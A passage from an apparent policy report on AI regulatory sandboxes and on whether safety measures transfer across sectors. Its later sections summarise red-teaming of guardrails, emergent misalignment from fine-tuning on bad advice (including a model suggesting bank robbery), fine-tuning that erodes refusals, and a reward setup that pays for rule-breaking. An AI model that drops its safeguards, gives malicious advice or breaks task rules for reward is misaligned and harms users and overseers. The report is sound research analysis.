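|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA's AI Airlock | 5 of about 40, then 7 of 51 | Medical products | Hallucinations, out-of-scope content, agreement with experts | For some products | For some products | Testing methods and device rules |
| HKMA's GenA.I. Sandbox, first cohort | 15 of more than 40 | Banking tools | Time saved, user ratings, similarity of wording | No | In at least one case | Engineering methods |
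| FCA's AI Live Testing | 7 firms, then 8 | Financial products close to launch | Evaluation due in early 2027 | Not yet | Not yet | How existing rules apply |
| BBC/EBU study | 4, picked by the testers | Public AI assistants | Answers with significant issues | Yes | Products named | Facts about products, and a reusable test |
| Singapore's pilot | 17 | Applications in ten industries | Different for each application | No | In some case studies | Testing methods |
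| Singapore's successor sandbox | 13 more by May 2026 | Applications, including agents | Different for each application | Confidential by default | Not always | Testing methods |

The Airlock accepted about one application in eight in its pilot phase and one in seven in Phase 2, while the HKMA accepted fewer than two proposals in five. Novel proposals had an advantage in Hong Kong, and Singapore's successor sandbox requires applications to add something new to the foundation's knowledge. Favouring novelty makes sense for organisers who want to learn as much as possible from a few cases, but the products they choose may not be typical of what most hospitals and banks buy.

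The pilots' clearest shared lesson is to build tests around a particular use and involve people who know the work. In Singapore, experts helped choose the risks, write the correct answers and check the LLM judges, and AI Verify Foundation warns that organisations underestimate how much of the experts' time this takes. Radiologists checked an AI grader in the Airlock, journalists marked the broadcasters' answers, and compliance staff handled a Hong Kong bank's uncertain cases.

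There is also wide support for monitoring applications after launch. The best evidence comes from the Airlock, where TORTUS's safeguards performed differently in virtual and live tests. The Singapore pilot adds mainly advice, because its testers could not use live production data. The foundation suggests recording when staff ignore or overrule an application, which a newsroom could do as easily as a clinic.

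This agreement is a little less impressive than it looks because the pilots share some participants. Advai, the FCA's technical partner, also tested an online fact-checker in Singapore. Testing firms earn money by designing tests for individual clients, so they have a commercial reason to find standard benchmarks inadequate. They are probably right, because a benchmark can't contain a hospital's records, but the evidence would be stronger if it came from organisations that don't sell testing.

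Experience with LLM judges was more mixed. A partner at the accounting firm PwC, which tested two of the Singapore applications, warns that a judge may be biased if it belongs to the same family of models as the application. PwC has not seen this in its own assessments, the partner adds. Philips fared worse with its AI grader in the Airlock. The tasks were different, so both accounts could be right. A good result for a judge on one task is weak evidence for using it on another.

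The pilots' measurements are much harder to combine than their advice, because the pilots counted such different things. Even measures with the same name can differ. The foundation points out that "faithfulness" may mean that the source supports everything in the AI's text, or only that nothing in the text contradicts the source. TORTUS invented a statement that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos. Nobody in the consultation had mentioned asbestos, so the statement would fail the stricter test but pass the looser one.

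Some participants in Singapore asked for standards that would give two testers the same result from the same system. In May 2026 the foundation announced a programme to accredit testing firms, planned for launch in the third quarter. Accreditation should help buyers find competent testers, but two competent firms could still report different faithfulness scores for the same application if they define faithfulness differently.

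## What the legal literature says regulators can learn from sandboxes

The AI pilots are too recent for anyone to have studied their long-term effects. Fintech sandboxes have been running since 2016, and both sides in the legal debate over AI sandboxes draw on that experience. But most of the quantitative evidence on fintech sandboxes is about how much money the participating firms raised.

### Sandboxes and start-up funding

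*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) tracks British fintech firms from 2014 to 2019. The FCA admitted firms in cohorts, which made it possible to compare firms that had just entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. The FCA had chosen both groups, so they differ less than firms that get into a sandbox and firms that don't. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, and were 50% more likely to raise any capital. A second comparison, with similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same increase in capital. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports better survival rates and more patents.

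The gains were largest for small and young firms, which investors know least about, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission to the sandbox signals quality to investors and that the FCA's case officers lower firms' regulatory costs.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found no evidence that entering the FCA's sandbox helped firms raise capital. They paired 38 sandbox firms with 38 start-ups from the same industry and founding year, then compared the sandbox firms both with those start-ups and with their own performance before entry. In an average quarter, 12.8% of the outside firms raised capital. Among sandbox firms, the figure was 19.6% before entry and 16.2% afterwards, a change that was not statistically significant. On this evidence,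 the FCA mostly picked firms that were already doing well.

With so few firms, the estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about six. A 50% increase on 19.6% would be nearly ten points, so the two studies seem to disagree. But Hellmann's team could have missed a smaller benefit.

The choice of comparison can also distort results when firms enter a sandbox at different times. Suppose firm A enters six months before firm B, and each raises an extra £30,000 in its first six months and an extra £10,000 in the next six. When B enters, its fundraising rises by £30,000 while A's falls by £20,000. Using A as the benchmark would put the effect of B's entry at £50,000, which is £20,000 too high. If the benefit grew over time, the same calculation would underestimate it.

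Cornelli's team found that the effect faded within a year, so this sort of error could have inflated their estimate, although their comparison with firms that never entered is less prone to it. In 2024, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan repeated the Cornelli team's analysis with a method that lets the effect differ between groups of entrants. The overall effect was not significant, and the positive result appeared to come from a single group.

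Hellmann and colleagues found signs of a wider benefit. After a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and more of them raised money. One possible reason is that other firms learn what the regulator accepts and can copy it. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in the UK agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the rise was significant in only some of the later quarters, and the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

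None of this measures safety, since a firm can raise more money and still sell a harmful product. Cornelli's team wrote in 2020 that it was too early to judge the effects on consumers or financial stability. If investors read admission to the sandbox as a mark of quality, customers may mistakenly do the same, although the FCA does not certify the products it admits. Critics call this "risk-washing". A hospital would be making a similar mistake if it chose a supplier because a bank had tested the same model in a sandbox.

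### Allen's objections

Law professor Hilary Allen, a long-standing critic of sandboxes, reviews their first ten years in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) and finds almost no hard evidence that they have improved public welfare. Three of her objections concern what regulators can learn.

Firms volunteer for sandboxes, so regulators learn nothing there about firms that designed their products to comply with existing law and don't need help, or about firms that deny the law applies to them. Regulators also choose among the applicants, often without clear criteria. The AI pilots, most of which also turned away the majority of their applicants, have the same weakness.

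Suppose 100 firms sell chatbots to banks, ten enter a sandbox, and three of those ten can't tell which version of a model they are running. The rate in the sandbox is 30%, but the rate across the industry could be anywhere from 3%, if no other firm has the problem, to 93%, if all the others do. The regulator would need information about the other 90 firms to narrow that range.

Regulators may also lose their objectivity. Once an agency has picked and helped a firm, the firm's failure makes the agency look bad. Allen describes such regulators as "cheerleaders". She adds that officials who get most of their information from industry can come to adopt its point of view, especially when they lack the technical knowledge to challenge what firms tell them. Both problems seem likely with AI, although a regulator can reduce the second by hiring its own experts, as the FCA did when it brought in Advai.

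Allen's third objection is that regulators don't share what they learn from sandboxes. An agency that wants its own firms to succeed has little reason to tell other agencies what went wrong. She compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when financial regulators failed to discuss risks that cut across their responsibilities. For a model used by both hospitals and banks, this objection may be the most serious of the three, because even a well-run sandbox can't help a regulator who never hears the results.

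Allen doubts that regulators need sandboxes to learn about technology. She cites a 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's special advocate on inclusive finance, which found that regulators could settle most questions raised in sandbox tests without live testing. Nearly two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. An "innovation hub", an office that answers firms' questions about the rules, is cheaper and can help many more firms.

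This argument is convincing for questions about what a rule means. In Phase 2 of the AI Airlock, for example, the MHRA explored four of the seven products through workshops alone. The argument is less convincing for questions about how a product behaves, because talking to TORTUS's maker would not have revealed the gap between the Context Guardrail's virtual and live results.

Allen also argues that generative AI has too few good uses to justify relaxing the rules. The hospitals and banks in the pilots have since found plenty of uses for generative AI, so that argument is out of date, but her points about learning do not depend on it.

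### Canadian crypto firms and a cross-border trial

The most detailed evidence on what regulators did with their knowledge comes from Douglas Sarro's *Sandbox Fictions* (2025), which studied how Canada's provincial securities regulators used sandboxes to supervise crypto-asset trading platforms. According to Allen, the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional securities, or after it had caused consumers enough harm to draw public attention. When the platforms were due to leave the sandbox, they still couldn't comply with the ordinary rules, and the regulators kept the exemptions rather than close the platforms.

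If AI regulators behave in the same way, a financial supervisor might quickly notice a chatbot that gives unlicensed investment advice, because human advisers do that too. It might be slower to notice that the chatbot's answers get worse when a supplier updates the model. Still, Sarro studied one country and one industry, which in Allen's view makes much of its money by avoiding rules. A clinical note-taker doesn't depend on an exemption to survive, so its regulator would find it easier to say no. The Canadian regulators may also have understood more than they acted on.

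Regulators have also tried to run one sandbox across borders. The Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators, opened applications for joint tests in October 2020, with 23 regulators taking part. Firms had to meet the entry criteria of every jurisdiction in which they wanted to test. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. When Allen wrote in 2025, there had been no second round.

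These regulators worked in the same industry and had broadly similar duties. A medical regulator and a banking regulator have less in common, so a joint sandbox for the two would probably be harder to run. But the trial failed mainly at admitting firms under several sets of rules at once and coordinating their tests. Sharing results is much easier, because a banking regulator could read the MHRA's report on TORTUS without any prior agreement between the two.

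### The case for judging sandboxes by learning

In a 2023 article that Allen quotes at length, law professor Wolf-Georg Ringe argues that an AI sandbox helps new products reach the market sooner, gives regulators a chance to find risks before consumers encounter them, and brings regulators and firms together to improve the rules. It can also adapt faster than legislation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Ringe thought parts of it were out of date before it became law.

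The point about speed is strong, since models change within months and laws take years. The claim about consumer protection is weaker because it describes what a sandbox could do. A sandbox protects consumers only if somebody tests for the right harms, and the Canadian experience suggests that regulators may not look for unfamiliar ones.

Other defenders of sandboxes would stop using innovation to measure their success. Ranchordás and Vinci (2024) describe innovation as hard to define and measure, and nobody knows how to produce it reliably. But a regulator can design a sandbox to collect evidence, by specifying what firms must report and by testing rules as well as products. On this view, a sandbox succeeds if officials understand a technology sooner than they would have by waiting for harm to appear, even if every firm in it goes bankrupt. This standard is better for judging what transfers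 to general-purpose models, because regulators can still learn from a failed product.

Supporters of the view that regulators can learn from sandboxes point to AI sandboxes in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand, some of which were still plans. None had a comprehensive AI law when they designed their sandboxes, so officials hoped to learn before writing rules. Mauritius describes its approach as learning by doing. Thailand specifies what information participants should report. Brazil's data protection authority wants firms to explain how their algorithms work but accepts that trade secrets limit what they will disclose.

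Colombia has achieved the most with its sandbox, which tested whether developers could build privacy protections into AI products from the start. The sandbox contributed to the country's first official guidance on AI and data protection, in 2024. That guidance also applies to firms that never took part, so at least one lesson about the rules extended beyond the sandbox.

The six cases mostly show what governments intended. The evidence comes from official documents, and researchers who looked for final reports found none. No scheme compared the results of different rules. Officials may well have learned a lot from working with firms, but outsiders can't check what they learned or whether it was correct.

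Macrae and Ansell (2024) provide closer evidence from an ethnographic study, in which they observed people at work in a British sandbox for AI in medical diagnosis. The regulators there recognised how much they didn't know, which made them willing to explore and to learn from the firms. Some found it uncomfortable to act as learners when people expected them to be authorities. Alaassar and colleagues (2020) interviewed regulators in five jurisdictions and also found that contact with firms improved officials' understanding of the technology's risks and of problems in their own rules.

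These studies contradict the most pessimistic reading of Allen, that regulators learn almost nothing. But officials may feel better informed and still be wrong, particularly if most of their information came from the firms. To rule that out, researchers would have to test the officials' judgement, perhaps by asking regulators with and without sandbox experience to find the faults in the same product.

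### Replies to the problem of selection

Defenders of sandboxes answer Allen's point about volunteers partly by noting that regulators without a sandbox already depend on industry for technical knowledge. Developers know far more about AI than officials do, and a supervised test at least lets officials see a product working. This is a fair reply to the charge of capture, but it doesn't make the firms in the sandbox any more typical.

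Another answer is to design sandboxes better. *The Sandbox Paradox*, from the Mercatus Center, an American think tank that favours free markets, recommends admitting as many qualified firms as possible and publishing detailed reports of all findings. It also suggests letting industry groups manage entry for their members, to reduce government favouritism. Wider entry would help, and publishing the findings would deal with much of the problem of isolated knowledge. But industry groups could have their own favourites, and a firm that denies the law applies to it will stay away however easy entry is.

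Defenders also propose bringing in consumer groups and independent researchers, who have less reason to want a product to succeed. These groups and researchers could ask about uses the maker never planned for, much as the Airlock's workshop participants did when they discussed Numan's health coach.

None of these measures makes the volunteers representative. A regulator that needs to know how common a problem is could survey a random sample of firms, including those that never applied to the sandbox, and require them to answer. In the example of 100 chatbot suppliers, officials would learn from the sandbox which question to ask and from the survey how many firms have the problem. The survey would cost little compared with a live test.

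### Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act

Sandboxes under the AI Act will be unusual because the Act covers many industries. Ahern points out that fintech sandboxes helped firms whose products did not fit existing law, while the EU's AI sandboxes will help firms comply with a law written for AI. The main users of the EU sandboxes will be companies preparing "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

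Some legal lessons could be easier to transfer when different sectors have to meet the same requirement. If a sandbox helps a recruitment company work out what the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement means in practice, a bank that uses AI to assess loans could use the same reasoning, even though its staff check different things. Advice from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on its own rules would not help a recruiter in this way.

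But each country will run its own sandbox or share one, and Ahern warns that authorities may interpret the same requirement differently. Firms could then look for the most lenient authority. Before the Act was final, Buocz, Pfotenhauer and Eisenberger (2023) pointed out how little guidance the draft gave countries on setting up a sandbox.

Ahern also criticises the Act for mixing the goals of helping innovation and helping firms comply. In its first call for applicants, Spain based 20% of the selection score on how innovative or technically complex a product was. Like the entry criteria in Hong Kong and Singapore, this favours unusual products. Ahern expects most participants' products to be close to launch, which leaves less room for experiment.

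The Act offers firms fairly little in return. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith can't be fined under the Act, but other laws still apply, and it remains liable for any harm it causes. At the end it gets a report on what it did and learned. Officials who later assess the product must take the report positively into account, but the report doesn't create a legal presumption that the product complies. Some scholars want such a presumption so that firms don't have to repeat the work. The legislators were probably right to leave it out, given how little a short test can prove, but without it, firms that already know how to comply may see no reason to apply, which would make the volunteers even less typical.

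Jokinen, Lagstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Regulatory Sandboxes*, expect the exit report to reassure investors and customers that a system has been vetted. That reassurance could attract more firms but also encourage the risk-washing that critics fear. A report would be less misleading if it set the explicit boundaries that Mukundan and colleagues recommend.

Jokinen and colleagues also stress that regulators will learn only if each sandbox reports back on problems with its own process and on unclear parts of the law. The Act requires national authorities to publish annual reports on incidents, lessons and recommendations, and to send them to EU bodies. Spain also plans to publish the technical guides from its sandbox and a report on best practice. The reports would do much to address Allen's complaint about isolated knowledge, provided they give details rather than general praise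 for cooperation.

Comparisons between countries need care because "sandbox" covers very different schemes. Ahern counted fintech sandboxes in 19 of the EU's 27 member states in 2024. *Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026), which separates supervised live testing from advice programmes and legal exemptions, finds only eleven in 30 European jurisdictions. A finding that "sandboxes work" may therefore apply to one type but not another.

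### When a legal trial can support a general rule

Governments experimented with laws long before such experiments were called sandboxes. An experimental law typically applies for a limited time or to a limited group, and officials evaluate the results before deciding whether to extend it. According to Ranchordás (2021), governments once used such laws mainly to encourage local self-government, but now use them to gather evidence and support innovation. Germany's government promotes "experimentation clauses", which let authorities depart from a rule for a trial. The British government plans powers to test regulatory approaches in medicine as well as new products, according to the UK Government's *Regulatory sandboxes*.

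A trial in which nothing went wrong is not enough to justify changing a rule for everyone. Suppose a law requires an employee to read every message that a bank's chatbot sends about a complaint. A regulator waives the requirement for ten banks for six months, and 1% of their customers report a serious error. Nobody can tell whether the waiver did harm without knowing what share of customers report serious errors when the requirement applies.

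The regulator could instead recruit 20 banks and pick ten at random for the waiver. If the trial is large enough and the error rate is 1% in both groups, the waiver probably made little difference to those 20 banks. But random assignment doesn't make the volunteers typical. Banks that distrust their chatbots may not have applied, and they are the ones most likely to need an employee to read the messages.

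Each bank in a sandbox also has a case officer and knows that the regulator is watching. When the waiver extends to 500 banks, most won't be supervised this closely. If the case officer prevented the errors, the trial shows only that the waiver is safe with close supervision, which the regulator probably can't provide for all of them. Banks may also behave better under a temporary waiver than a permanent one. A bank is unlikely to dismiss its complaints staff for a six-month waiver, so they will still be there when the chatbot gets something wrong.

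Pearl and Bareinboim's approach to experiments also applies here. A regulator extending a rule should state what it assumes will stay the same, such as the level of supervision, and check those assumptions where it can. It could extend the waiver in stages, first to banks that hadn't volunteered, and restore the rule if errors rise. Sabel and Zeitlin, who study "experimentalist governance", favour treating rules as provisional and revising them with experience. This can fail in practice, as the Canadian exemptions show, because a rule is hard to restore once firms depend on its absence.

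### Lessons that survive the criticisms

Regulators can learn some things from a single good example in a sandbox. One product can show that a health law rules out a useful diagnostic tool by requiring a doctor to see the patient in person, and that obstacle is real however unusual the firm is. One product can also reveal a gap in the law, such as the absence of any duty to tell a clinic when its supplier changes the model. Claims about how common or how safe something is depend much more on who took part.

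| Lesson from a sandbox | Does it depend on typical volunteers? | Could a regulator's enthusiasm distort it? | What would make it useful elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule is unclear, has a gap or blocks a useful product | No | A little, if firms exaggerate the burden | A comparison with the other sector's law |
| A product or model can fail in a particular way | No | It may stay unpublished | The model version and the steps to reproduce it |
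| A test can detect a certain fault | Hardly | A little | The full method, including what it missed |
| Most firms handle a risk well | Yes | Yes | A survey of firms outside the sandbox |
| Regulators can safely relax a rule | Yes | Yes | A comparison group and a gradual extension |

A regulator that wants the firms in its sandbox to succeed has no reason to invent faults in their products, which makes the failures it reports more credible. A banking regulator can therefore take a published failure from a medical sandbox seriously. It has more reason to doubt a report that everything went well, especially if the medical regulator wrote it with the firm's help.

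The legal literature mostly treats a sandbox as a place to learn about rules, and its criticisms of sandboxes weaken those lessons least. It covers technical lessons much less, such as whether a model that failed in a clinic will fail in the same way at a bank. That depends on how the model works, and improving a sandbox's admissions policy cannot settle it.

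## Whether safeguards and training carry from one subject to another

A bank and a clinic that buy products built on the same model get much of the same safety work. The model's developer has trained it to refuse some requests, and the supplier may have added a ready-made guardrail from another company. If that work is effective in every subject, the people running a sector pilot have less to check. Experiments since 2025 suggest that only some of it is, and that bad behaviour can also spread from one subject to another.

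### General guardrails on financial questions

Many ready-made guardrails are language models that a developer has fine-tuned to sort text into safe and unsafe, based on a list of categories such as violence, hate speech and criminal planning. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these guardrails recognise what a financial firm needs to block.

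The researchers, most of them at the financial data company Bloomberg, drew up 14 categories of risk for investment firms and their technology suppliers. Some, such as offensive language, discrimination and the exposure of personal data, would apply in any industry. Others come from financial rules. "Financial services misconduct" covers market manipulation, bribery and the use of non-public information. "Financial services impartiality" covers recommendations, such as telling a customer to buy a share, forecasting its price or naming a good broker.

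In four red-teaming events, participants tried to get unsafe answers from financial question-answering systems. Annotators judged 5,898 of the 10,400 inputs unsafe. Researchers then ran the inputs through four guardrails and measured recall, the share of unsafe inputs each one flagged. They also rewrote each guardrail's instructions to describe the financial categories and repeated the test.

| Guardrail | Recall on all unsafe inputs | Recall on requests for recommendations | The same, with new instructions | Ordinary business questions wrongly flagged, with new instructions |
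|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 32% | 35% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 5% | 16% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 0% | 73% | 32.8% |

Almost every version of the guardrails failed to flag "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the American stock market. The scoring was generous, since a guardrail got credit for flagging an input even if it gave the wrong reason. The guardrails did even worse on the systems' answers, which tend to be long. With their usual instructions, none caught more than 12% of the unsafe answers.

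Only ShieldGemma improved much with new instructions, but it then flagged about a third of the 649 ordinary questions that experts had written as a check. If one customer question in 100 asks for a recommendation, then out of 10,000 questions this version of ShieldGemma would catch 73 of the 100 it should stop. It would also flag about 3,250 of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is so many false alarms that a bank would soon switch it off.

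Gehrmann and colleagues think fine-tuning is the cause. Each guardrail was trained to recognise its own list of categories, and describing new ones in its instructions can't replace that training. The results fit this explanation, because the guardrails generally did catch inputs about crime, violence and racial discrimination that closely resembled their original categories.

But performance also fell in a category that the guardrails were built for. Llama Guard 3's developers reported an F1 score of 0.94 on their own test. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) The model scored 0.34 on the Bloomberg team's examples of violence, weapons, self-harm and similar topics. ShieldGemma fell from 0.83 to 0.55 and AEGIS from 0.76 to 0.58. The researchers attribute only a small part of the drop to slight differences in definitions.

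In fairness, the guardrails were not built to enforce securities law. A general benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, accepts financial advice as long as it comes with a disclaimer. That is a reasonable rule for a general chatbot, but a regulated firm may have to block the same answer. A general guardrail might also block a legitimate question, such as an analyst asking whether a company has ever used child labour. A supplier can instead build a guardrail for one job, as TORTUS's maker did for clinical notes.

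### Guardrails in eight subjects

The four guardrails in the Bloomberg test are not the best available. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guardrails in eight subjects: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, computer code, cybersecurity and general regulation. The team extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, then used language models to write examples that broke each rule and similar examples that complied with it.

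On Poly-Guard's finance examples, recall ranged from zero for three guardrails to 86% for the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian, so at least one guardrail sold for general use did well on a financial test. However, those examples cover fraud, disinformation, insider trading and money laundering. That is much closer to the Bloomberg team's misconduct category than to investment advice, and the guardrails that both teams tested did somewhat better there than on requests for recommendations. Llama Guard 3 caught 37% of the Bloomberg team's misconduct examples and 49% of Poly-Guard's finance examples.

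Granite Guardian's score is therefore weak evidence of whether it would block a customer's question about which fund to buy. A bank worried about unlicensed advice could easily buy a guardrail that has an excellent "finance" score but protects against a different risk.

A guardrail can also have high recall while doing a poor job of separating unsafe text from safe text. Llama Guard 2 caught 83% of the unsafe finance examples, but its F1 score implies a precision of only about 53%. Because the unsafe examples had safe counterparts, flagging text at random would give a precision of roughly 50%. Granite Guardian's implied precision is about 95%.

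Newer versions of Llama Guard improved on one subject and got worse on another. Between Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, recall on social media messages rose from 36% to 49% and then 55%. On examples based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, it fell from 60% to 25% and then 3%. The same upgrade could improve a news outlet's filter for reader comments and make a hospital's filter for privacy breaches much worse, so neither could rely on the other's tests of the new version.

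Neither Poly-Guard's examples nor the Bloomberg team's represent the questions a bank gets on an ordinary day. Language models generated Poly-Guard's examples, so real users may phrase things differently. The Bloomberg team's examples came from people who were trying to break the system.

### How wrong answers in one subject affect others

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one narrow subject can make it behave badly across many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it on insecure computer code.

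*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether bad advice has the same effect. It covered eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions that a user might ask, then gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. The team fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers.

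They then gave every copy the same 44 test questions, which ranged from how to cure a hangover to what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or encouraged something illegal or unethical, but not if it was merely wrong.

Training on wrong answers in any one of the eight subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers in the same subjects did not. One copy trained only on wrong advice about cars first suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones, and a supplier checking its training data is more likely to miss them.

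The same thing happened when the team trained a different OpenAI model by rewarding wrong answers instead of giving it wrong answers to copy. Because a reward carries much less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training was strengthening something the model already contained.

To find out what that was, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns. They looked for patterns that became more active after the bad training. One, which they named the "toxic persona", was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened this pattern in the original GPT-4o, its replies became misaligned. When they weakened it in the misaligned copies, the replies improved.

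Wang and colleagues' explanation starts with the text that models first learn from, which contains many kinds of character, including villains and people who give sarcastic bad advice. Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers about cars strengthens the patterns linked to those characters, because stronger patterns make such answers more likely. The same patterns also affect what the model writes about money, health and everything else. The steering experiments are good evidence for this explanation, though the researchers say they have a limited understanding of how the patterns produce particular behaviours.

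### How likely the spread is in practice

A supplier is unlikely to train a medical product on 6,000 wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong, compared with three quarters for computer code. Hospital records contain mistakes, but an error rate of one in four would be unusually high. The team also fine-tuned models on ordinary text written by people, and found broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned.

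In the same mixtures, the toxic persona pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the answers were wrong, too few for the 44 questions to reveal a problem. A supplier that can inspect its model's internal activity might use this as an early warning. Most banks and clinics can't inspect that activity because the developer keeps the model closed.

Including ordinary conversation in the training data seems to help keep harmful training in one subject from spreading to others. For *Activation Oracles*, a paper mainly about reading models' internal activity, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. General chat made up half of each training set. Five of the models showed almost no emergent misalignment. The sixth, a small Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned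 answers 18% of the time, plus or minus eight percentage points.

A training set with half its examples bad did surprisingly little damage here, given that a quarter was enough in the OpenAI experiment. The models were different, and the test had only ten questions. Wang and colleagues also diluted wrong health advice with correct health advice, whereas the good examples here were general chat, which covers many subjects and may do more to preserve normal behaviour outside the subject of the bad examples. Neither paper tests that explanation directly. If it is right, a supplier fine-tuning a model for one industry should keep some training data from outside it.

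Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, looked more closely at which replies go wrong. They trained 11 smaller models on three of the OpenAI team's sets of wrong advice, on cars, careers and education. Misalignment increased in all 11, but by very different amounts. OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before this training, but about 45% of its answers were misaligned after it was trained on the wrong career advice.

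The results behind that average varied widely between questions. The model did worst on questions about safety, such as what to do about chest pain or a child who has swallowed a battery. It did better, though still badly, on questions about its political beliefs or what it would do as ruler of the world. Paulo and colleagues point out that the safety questions are closest to the training data, since they also ask for advice.

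Some of what researchers call emergent misalignment may therefore be fairly simple: a model that has learned to give bad advice on one subject also gives it on others. This is more worrying for a hospital than a model that writes about ruling the world, because telling a patient to ignore chest pain could kill them, while talk of world domination would embarrass the supplier. A test made up mostly of philosophical questions would underestimate this danger.

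### Specialised models with weaker safeguards

Suppliers who build for one profession usually fine-tune on harmless data, but even this can weaken a model's safeguards. In 2024, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples could substantially reduce how often a model refuses harmful requests. One Hong Kong bank used ten times as many examples to teach a model to write suspicious-transaction reports. This doesn't show that the bank's model became unsafe, but banks would be wise to test a model's refusals before and after fine-tuning.

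People now make many specialised models by attaching small add-ons, shared online, to a general model. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, studied such add-ons in eight professional subjects, including medicine, law and chemistry. Harmful prompts succeeded 69.8% of the time with add-ons trained only on professional material, and 1.4% of the time when the team mixed safety examples into the same training.

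Those two numbers reflect missing safety, because the researchers started from models that had not yet learned to refuse anything, so refusals could come only from the add-on. In a separate comparison, they used models that already had safety training, and 54% of harmful prompts succeeded once the add-ons were in place. That setup is closer to a supplier customising a finished commercial model, and the result suggests that the model's original training gave limited protection.

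Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) also argue that specialising a model erodes its safety. They tested three specialists on two standard sets of harmful prompts. The medical model refused 34.5% of them, the finance model 28.1% and the mathematics model 11.5%. These rates are low, but the medical and finance models still refused more than an unspecialised Llama model without safety training, which refused 16.9%. The results show that specialists can be unsafe, but not how much safety they lost through specialisation.

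Both teams then tried to restore refusals without retraining. Chawla and colleagues let a small, well-behaved model influence the first few words of each reply, then the specialist model wrote the rest alone. Refusal rates rose to 88.5% for the medical model, 91.1% for the finance model and 76.4% for the mathematics model. The same small model worked for all three, so this safeguard carried across subjects rather well.

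The method's faults also carried over. When the researchers applied it to the unspecialised Llama model, refusals of harmless requests doubled from 11% to 22% on one test and rose from about 6% to 40% on another. A clinic could not use a product that refused so many legitimate questions about drug doses. On a harder set of adversarial prompts, the medical model's refusals rose only from 14.1% to 16.2%, while the finance model's fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. Refusals were counted by searching for set phrases, which may explain part of the fall, but a separate judge model also rated the finance model slightly less safe on that set than before.

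Arazzi and colleagues trained pairs of add-ons on the same professional material, one with safety examples and one without. They then trained another network to turn the unsafe version into something like the safe one, and applied it to add-ons that were not in its training data. The success rate of harmful prompts fell from about 70% to about 13%, and the repaired add-ons kept most of their professional knowledge.

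The researchers also used the pairs to compare the corrections that different subjects needed. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average between subjects was 0.028. The change that made a medical add-on safe had almost nothing in common with the change that made a legal one safe. Older methods that apply one fixed correction to everything achieved little. Arazzi and colleagues ran two of them, each in its native set-up, and harmful successes fell only from 54% to 47% and 44%.

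Yet the new method worked on subjects that the researchers left out of its training. Omitting academic work, biomedicine and chemistry one at a time raised the success rate of harmful prompts by 0.7 to 6.7 points on one measure. So the way of working out a correction carried over, although the correction itself did not. In the sector pilots, too, a testing procedure was often reusable but its results were not.

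Each general model needs its own repair network, and whoever applies the repair needs access to the add-on's internal numbers. A hospital that rents a closed model through the internet has neither the network nor that access.

### Safety training that carries over

Good behaviour can also spread between subjects. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on correct health advice. After about 120 examples, only 0.5% of its answers to the 44 questions were still misaligned. Correct code, which matched the subject of the original training, worked only slightly better.

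In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained two copies of a small model on simulated office tasks, which are closer to the work that companies give AI agents. The instructions stated the rules, such as a limit on paid services or a requirement for up-to-date evidence before publishing a report. The model could finish every task within the rules but earn a higher reward by breaking them. One copy learned from the reward alone, while the other also lost a point for any attempt in which it broke a rule.

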